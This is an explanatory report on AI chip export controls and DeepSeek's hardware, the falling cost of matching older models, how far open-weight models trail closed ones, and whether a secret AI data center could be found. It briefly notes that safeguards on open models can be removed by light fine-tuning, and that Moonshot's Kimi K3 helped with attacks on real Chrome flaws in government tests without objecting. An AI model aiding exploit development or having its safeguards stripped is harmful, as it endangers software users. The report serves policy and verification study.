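The October 2023 rule replaced the test that the H800 had been designed to pass. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that officials could also require notice of chips just under the new limit. But Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s legally for about a year before the change, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 without breaking any rule. V3 is therefore weak evidence about the stricter rule, even though it was released fourteen months after the change.

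The December 2024 rule addressed production in China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS also claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States, as the title of its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), indicates.

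A month later, the outgoing Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries: close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing, and dozens of others received national quotas. The Trump administration dropped the plan before companies had to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS instead warned cloud companies about training models for Chinese customers, and warned everyone that using Huawei's Ascend chips might violate American law.

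American officials also disagreed about what the controls were for. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time of the H200 decision, argued that selling to China would discourage Huawei and others from catching up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, replied that companies already breaking the rules would not honor a condition against military use. Beijing itself restricted imports of Nvidia chips, which complicated the argument.

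### Smuggled, rented and Chinese chips

Some chips reached China illegally. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips using false shipping papers. At about $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Prosecutors did not link the chips to DeepSeek.

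The official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and probably kept them at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Washington has never allowed Blackwells to be sold to China. The official wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and expected the company to remove technical traces of their use.

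Better evidence came from the model itself. Training begins with random weights, whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, describes a search through about 6 trillion possible combinations for those that reproduced the traces. V4 Pro matched a Blackwell type with 152 cores, and the smaller V4 Flash matched one with 148. The strongest match for each of the six Chinese models identified as Blackwell was at least 49 standard deviations, while chance alone should have produced about 8 at most. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

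Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4 Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. It acknowledges that the traces come from the chip that created the starting weights, and that it only infers that the same chips probably did the training. It also acknowledges that the traces do not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got them or whether anyone broke the law.

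DeepSeek could have used such chips legally by renting them. American rules covered selling chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but mostly did not cover selling them computing time. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centers in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Moonshot seems to have bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds, according to an American government claim reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

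Chinese-made chips were the remaining option. DeepSeek tested one of V4's main methods for coordinating its experts, which are specialized parts of the model, on both Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's. The method ran at least 1.5 times as fast as strong alternatives. The published speeds are for running a finished model and generating practice answers, so they don't show that Huawei's chips could train V4 from scratch. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model entirely on other specialized chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model. But Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, described a "massive shortfall" of Chinese AI chips. DeepSeek has since begun hiring engineers to design its own chips.

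### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS acted to restrict access to rented chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to provide chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.

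The rule adds up computing power across linked data centers, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by dividing its contract among connected sites. It also covers middlemen. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data center refuses to identify its customers. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license whoever the customer is, unless the recipient is based in the United States and reports every month. Licenses remain possible because BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

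A cluster of 2,000 Blackwells would be far over the limit, but a patient developer could still do a lot below it. With 750 H100s, the developer could repeat V3's final run in about five months. It could also rent from several unconnected companies, though it would then have difficulty using the chips together for one model. The limit's main effect may be on information, because data centers will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and keep records, which few had reason to do before.

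### The June 2026 suspension

Chip controls cannot stop a company from buying answers from an American model and training on them. In June 2026, the US government tried to control the models themselves through a license requirement, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone.

The suspension was brief, but it showed that a government can cut off a closed model immediately, whereas a chip already sold keeps working for years. It also showed that other customers suffer when a company does not know who its users are. A longer suspension would have prevented new distillation of those two models but would not have recovered answers that someone had already copied.

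### Failed controls or a binding limit

Critics of the controls point to how close DeepSeek came to the leading models. Its engineers estimated that V4 Pro trailed them by three to six months in reasoning. In August, the company reported a score of 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, against 88 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities*. These are DeepSeek's own tests, and one benchmark is weak evidence of overall ability. Still, open models have generally trailed closed ones by months, not years. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that even the most effective chip controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target.

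The other reading is that chips remained DeepSeek's main constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes Liang as saying that the company never lacked money and that its problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips." In June 2025, reports blamed a shortage of Nvidia chips for delays to R2, the planned successor to R1. When V4 Pro came out, DeepSeek announced higher prices and a surcharge at peak times. A shortage of computing power could explain this, but the company also needed to show investors some income.

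| | V3 | V4 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Training chips | 2,048 H800s | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells (estimate) | Site with about 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| Source of the figures | Company report; compute calculated from it | Compute calculated from the company report; chips from Unemployment Labs | Epoch AI |

V4 Pro's pre-training used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and about half of what GPT-4 used three years earlier. This partly reflects the efficiency of DeepSeek's methods. It also suggests that DeepSeek could not train at the leaders' scale, since the same methods would have produced a stronger model with more chips.

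The Blackwell evidence weakens the critics' best example. If DeepSeek trained V4 on a couple of thousand of the newest American chips, the model would show that the controls were badly enforced or did not cover rented chips, and it would not prove that a company can catch up without the newest chips. The record better fits the view that the controls kept DeepSeek small and made it spend effort on saving compute, but were too leaky to keep it out of the field. How far ahead it would be with unrestricted access to chips is unknown, because every Chinese developer has worked under the same controls.

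This outcome is a partial success for a government that wants to keep its lead in the largest training runs, but close to a failure if the aim is to prevent China from having a particular capability, because the capability arrived a few months later in a model that anyone could download.

### What an inspector would have missed

Like arms control inspectors, American officials wanted to know how many advanced chips DeepSeek had and where it kept them, although the company never agreed to any inspection and an export control is not a treaty. The officials had intelligence services, customs records and the manufacturer's cooperation, but in February 2026 they still offered the public only an unnamed official's statement about Inner Mongolia.

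The clusters were small. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have drawn at most about 3.5 megawatts, estimated by the method Epoch AI used for Grok 4. That is a third of a percent of the power available at New Carlisle, and a building with that demand looks like any other modest data center. The best-known compute thresholds would not have helped either, because V4 Pro's pre-training used only about a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

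An inspector in China could check the correctness of a declaration by counting the chips at each listed site. To judge its completeness, the inspector would have to account for the A100s bought before 2022, the H800s bought in 2023, the smuggled chips, and the computing time rented in Malaysia or elsewhere. Sales records cover the first two reasonably well. Estimates of the number of untraceable chips vary widely, and a rented chip may appear on another country's list or on none.

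Published weights are an unexpected new source of evidence. A private researcher used them to identify the type of chip used for V4, which satellite images could not have shown. But the method works only on released models, and only after training is over. A developer that knew about it could evade it by generating the starting weights on permitted hardware and then training on hidden chips.

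## The falling cost of matching an earlier model

DeepSeek was trying to match the newest American models. Matching an older model is much easier, because chips keep getting cheaper and training methods keep improving. The best public record of this trend is for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, because programmers now compete to reproduce it as fast as they can.

### GPT-2, seven years later

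Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, runs nanochat, a small open-source program that trains a language model from scratch. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he estimates what the original run cost:

32 chips × 168 hours × $8 an hour ≈ $43,000

The inputs to this estimate come from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of GPT-2 on the website Hugging Face, so it is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own figure. A new model must beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, to count as a match.

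The first version of nanochat needed about 12 hours on a rented server with eight H100 chips, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *nanochat*. At $24 an hour, that is about $290. At the end of January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's new result of 3.04 hours and about $73. The cost of matching the earlier model had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40.

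The competitors shortened training by using 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches of text. Switching to a better dataset cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The last gains came from "autoresearch", in which an AI agent changes the training program and tests the results by itself. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, counts these gains as anecdotal evidence that agents can speed up AI research.

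GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards. Nanochat documentation hosted by Mintlify compares a model of this grade to a kindergartener and puts its training compute at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 12 million times as much. The competitors also tune their programs for one score, which OpenAI did not do in 2019. The record shows how far the cost of an old result can fall, but the cost may fall at a different rate for larger models.

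### Cheaper chips and better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the path from money to performance into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with those operations performs:

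performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(i))

Cheaper computation and methods that need less of it both lower the cost of matching an earlier model, and their effects multiply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, or about 6 times as many over seven years. Better methods would have to explain the other factor of 100 in the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, an improvement of about 1.9-fold a year.

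The split between chips and methods depends on which hardware trend one uses. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every two years, which would attribute a factor of 11 to chips and about 50 to methods. Newer chips can also handle shorter numbers, which may have added up to another factor of ten. But that gain is partly due to programmers such as DeepSeek's, who made training work at lower precision.

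Other models have become cheaper to match too. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that identified 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of images. By 2021 it cost $5. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer can reach the same level of capability with less compute. The usual figure for language models is about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a known relationship between a model's error in predicting text, L, its number of weights, N, and the amount of text it learned from, D:

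L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants that Ho and colleagues fitted to the data. They then treated each year of progress as if it made the model and its dataset larger. For example, a 2023 model with a billion weights might predict text as well as a much larger model from 2018. The growth rates that best fitted the 231 results implied that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. The study covered only pre-training, not what developers do to a model afterwards.

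In December 2025, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers published a higher estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, so the scale can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. Then they related capability, C, to training compute, F:

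C = k × ln F + b

The slope k shows how much capability a developer gains from more compute alone, and b stands for the quality of its methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes built with the same methods, and they had enough data only for three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average was k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

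e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is based on only twelve Llama models. The estimated improvement is fivefold a year for the oldest generation, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for the third. Including statistical uncertainty, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

The highest of the three estimates uses the simplest method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher (2025) asked how quickly others could match a result once someone had achieved it. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, he listed the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an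 average weighted toward the scores with better data.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate what he was measuring. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed to match an earlier model would fall 40-fold in a year.

DeepSeek's V3 took about 150 times less compute than Grok 4. For each rate, the table shows how long it would take before a run the size of V3's could match Grok 4, if the rate held and nothing else changed.

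| Yearly fall in compute | What the researchers measured | Time until a V3-sized run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | Combined score on 38 tests, without distilled models | 2.8 years |
| 16-fold | Cheapest model at each test score, 2023–2025, median | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | The same, weighted average | 1.2 years |

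### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from what each study was meant to measure. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated how much methods had improved at the frontier, so they excluded models distilled from stronger ones. Scher included them because a developer trying to catch up can use whatever already exists. In an early demonstration of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. A newcomer can save compute this way only after someone else has paid to train the stronger model.

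Scher's method is also sensitive to a few unusual models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would be an improvement of more than 200 million-fold, but it mostly shows that xAI had used more compute than it needed. Scher left out the least certain compute estimates, including Grok 4's, but his results for individual scores still ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

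Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, at first attributed the high result to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher recalculated without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. His other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train for the tests themselves, and newer reasoning models need less training partly because they do more computing each time someone uses them. Even so, he agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of landing between twofold and 200-fold. Shah's forecast for the same measure worked out to about 13-fold.

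Any single rate has the further problem that a new method may save more compute in a large run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the older design it replaced, the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times, mostly from the transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

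If the pattern holds, some of the progress that earlier studies credited to a steady flow of inventions came from using two old inventions at increasing scale. A small developer would gain less from published methods than the average rate suggests. The pattern may also help explain why, in Scher's data, the cost of matching GPT-2, a small model that already used a transformer, fell more slowly than the cost of matching larger models.

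Better data probably matters as well. Epoch AI's author, who worked on both of the Ho papers, thinks that data and scale both play an important role, but is not sure that either can fully account for the measured gains. The author's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. All the evidence points to a fall of several-fold a year, but it is not strong enough to support a more precise number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors trying to detect training to a given capability must monitor more and more compute over time, or monitor a large share of it from the start.

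### What efficiency does for two developers

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which also helps the developer with the largest budget.

Suppose a leader spends $500 million on a training run and a follower spends $5 million. The leader's first model has a new capability, X. Chips improve 1.3-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so each dollar buys about four times as much effective compute every year. The last three columns show what each developer's run would have cost at the efficiency of year 0.

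| Year | Cost of reaching X | Follower, $5 million a run | Leader, $500 million a run | Leader, spending 2.4 times more each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $5 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $125 million | $20 million | $2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 2 | $31 million | $80 million | $8 billion | $46 billion |
| 3 | $8 million | $320 million | $32 billion | $442 billion |
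| 4 | $2 million | $1.3 billion | $128 billion | $4.2 trillion |

The follower reaches X after about 3.3 years without raising its budget. By then, even a leader that has kept its spending flat can train a model equivalent to 100 times its first run. Efficiency alone therefore leaves the ratio between the two at 100 to 1.

The gap widens when the leader also spends more. In the last column, the leader's budget grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the most expensive runs. The ratio passes 1,000 to 1 in the third year. The follower would need more than five years to match what the leader can do at that point, compared with 3.3 years for X.

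Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first and others will acquire them later. The delay leaves time to test the model, warn governments and build defenses. A company whose model can find software flaws, for instance, could help repair them before weaker models can exploit them. This doesn't work in every field, because a better model for designing proteins may not produce a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to make.

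The example also assumes that both developers learn of every improvement at once, but the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. The leader loses its advantage, however, where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and more spending would not make them much more useful. Some capabilities never had a high barrier. The first version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP.

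### How far open-weight models trail

So far, the follower has had to train its own model. If another company publishes its model's weights, the follower can skip the training and the several-year wait.

On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, so by this measure open models were not catching up. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

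In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

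These estimates may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could be measurement error, because testers often access open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

The gap also looks wider on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model helped with the attacks without objecting. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than any earlier open model but remained far behind the leading American ones. The lag is therefore probably between a few months and a year, still much shorter than the follower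 in the example would have to wait.

### Running and adapting a downloaded model

To run a model, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory, which takes roughly the number of weights times the size of each. At 4 bits each, 27 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. Willison's blog lists a post about running a Qwen model of that size on his laptop.

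The strongest open models need a server. At 8 bits each, V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need nine chips. Compressing them to 4 bits loses some quality but lets them fit on a single server with eight H100s, which costs about $24 an hour to rent. The computer has to store all the weights even though V3 uses only a small part of them for each word.

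Adapting a model takes more memory than running it if the user wants to change every weight. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer stores the planned corrections and a record of earlier ones as well as the weights themselves. For V3 that means more than 130 H100s. But most users can avoid this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of new ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. The same technique can remove safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions this risk as the main drawback of open models.

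Chips still matter for anyone who wants to run many copies of a model. One server can support a single hacker, but a campaign against thousands of targets needs far more. That gives companies with large data centers an advantage in defense even after a model has spread, but it doesn't prevent smaller attacks. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each.

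### Why nobody can recall a model

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, close an account, or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It gives up these powers when it publishes the weights. It can delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but people who already have copies can pass them on. If someone later discovers that the model can do something dangerous, the company cannot fix those copies. Pilz and colleagues therefore call publication irreversible.

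A leak or a theft has the same result without the company's consent. Theft may be worse for an inspector, because the owner still has the weights and may not notice that anyone copied them. Even if the police find the thief, they cannot establish that no other copy exists. A promise to delete weights is also nearly impossible to verify, because a copy can sit on a disk in a drawer, using no electricity.

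Fissile material, by contrast, cannot be copied. By the IAEA's count, a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and ten bombs take 80. A thief who steals enough for one bomb cannot turn it into enough for two, and no longer has it once the authorities recover it. A state that wants a larger arsenal has to keep its reactors or centrifuges running. Inspectors can therefore limit the number of weapons by controlling production, even after the design is widely known.

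Once a model's weights are out, the only limit comparable to the supply of plutonium is the number of chips available to run them. Each running copy takes up memory and processing time, so the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. But a chip can be reused as soon as a job ends, whereas plutonium used in one bomb is not available for the next.

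## Whether a secret AI data center could be found

A state could sign a limit on training runs, list its data centers, let inspectors count the chips in them, and still run an undeclared cluster. Iraq similarly ran a weapons program next to buildings that inspectors visited. Unlike a secret enrichment plant, which releases telltale particles, a hidden cluster gives off little except heat and noise. The chance of finding it depends mostly on its size.

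*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the limit, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most concern chips already under monitoring. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute that matters gets smaller. A lower limit makes the other two tasks more expensive, but they remain possible because new chips still come from a few known factories and inspectors can check each monitored chip individually. If the tracking of new chips works, the search only has to succeed once, at the start of the agreement, because the hidden stock cannot grow.

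### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips. There are far more data centers, and at the time of the paper over 80 percent of their electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited them all would mostly find no AI chips, and would have to ask for access to buildings that run a government's classified networks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

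Sales records could also help reveal a secret data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, would have governments collect several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers, then compare them with what each owner declares. Foreign inspectors could check a sample. According to the draft, even a classified program probably bought its chips from a traceable seller at some point.

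Existing data shows how complete such a count might be. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

| Chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has asked about their chips. That figure limits the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips,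 although Epoch AI never tried to include small sites.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. The think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 (range: 10,000 to several hundred thousand). Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025 and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have arrived. But Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is higher, since most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. The MIRI draft gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

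Even 300,000 H100-equivalents would fill thirty clusters of 10,000. There is no sign that anyone has assembled them into such clusters, and a government would first have to gather them from many buyers. Still, the IAEA tries to detect when enough plutonium for a single bomb goes missing, and no one can yet count chips nearly that precisely.

### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw. The figure comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a precise limit, and an intelligence agency with better images may detect smaller sites.

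The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which is unusual for a building that may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they too can photograph only the outside of the building, and a government can close its airspace.

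A limit stated in megawatts corresponds to more computing power every year because, according to Scher and Thiergart, chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold ten times as much computing power after five years. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then be no easier to see than one of 10,000 is today.

Searching a whole country for a data center is also harder than recognizing one in a photograph. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that its map omits many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to significant computing power. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because companies keep some rental deals secret. Researchers in the United States can consult building permits and company documents, but a secretive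 government would not publish such records.

### Electricity, suppliers and staff

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after hours. This pattern narrows the search, but smelters, chemical plants and cold-storage warehouses also run around the clock. So do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Construction since then will have raised both figures.

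*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring and infrared imaging as ready for rough detection, but notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. That rate matters a great deal for small sites because there are so many of them. If a method wrongly flagged one site in twenty, inspectors would have to visit 50 innocent sites among 1,000 large ones, but 1,000 among 20,000 small ones. The MIRI draft accepts some unnecessary visits and suggests that inspectors could visit every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a data center. Power monitoring would also require utilities to share their records, which leave out data centers that generate their own power.

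*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so the firms that sell them may have records showing where the parts went. It also proposes comparing declared data centers with their building plans, as nuclear inspectors do, in case one contains a hidden room with its own cluster. Instruments that detect vibration or sound could help confirm a suspicion, including about an underground site, but only from close by, so they are of little use for a wide search.

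Workers could reveal a secret data center that cameras miss. Someone has to install the cooling, connect the cables and replace faulty parts. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 10,000 H100s would be interrupted almost five times a day. Software can fix some of these faults, but people who know what the cluster is would still need regular access to it. Governments could also watch for AI researchers who leave their usual jobs, although only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied include this.

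The MIRI draft rates whistleblowers as very useful for international verification for all but the smallest cluster size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates their effectiveness as high against private groups but low against states, because one government's whistleblower program cannot easily reach or protect insiders in another country. Nuclear history partly supports both ratings. Intelligence tips exposed several secret sites, but outsiders missed the scale of Iraq's nuclear program even though it had thousands of workers.

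The table brings this evidence together by cluster size. Prices assume $30,000 a chip.

| | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | 0.1 MW | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100–150 MW |
| **Cost of chips** | $3 million | $30 million | $300 million | $3 billion |
| **Satellite images** | Nothing distinctive | Looks like a hospital or hotel | Usually recognizable, unless concealed | Difficult to conceal |
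| **Utility records** | One of millions of similar customers | Resembles many mid-sized customers | Visible, but could be another industry | Comparable to heavy industry |
| **Sales records** | A small order, easily missed | May identify the buyer | Likely to identify the buyer | A gap this size should stand out |
| **Staff and suppliers** | Very few people know | Few people know | More builders and technicians | Large workforce, especially during construction |

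### Where the estimates disagree

Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The MIRI draft, by contrast, plans for authorities to locate every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth.

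These positions are closer than they look, because a 6-megawatt cluster is below the satellite limit and a cluster of 10,000 is at it. Scher is an author of both. The draft's timetable also depends on governments searching their own territory in good faith and legally requiring owners to report. Nobody has tried this plan. If a government is hiding a cluster, the draft relies on foreign intelligence, satellites and inspections, which are expected to continue long after the first search. MIRI's response to the objection that states would cheat is that many of these methods overlap, so a project would have to escape all of them.

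Overlap does help. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of finding a site, together they would have a chance of

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

But the methods may not be independent, since a government that deceives one of them is presumably trying to deceive the others.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about larger sites. They expect outsiders to find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody has tried to conceal. They cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000, though they consider this difficult at the upper end. They did not study concealment in depth and left out legal and political obstacles, which could prevent a search even if it were technically possible.

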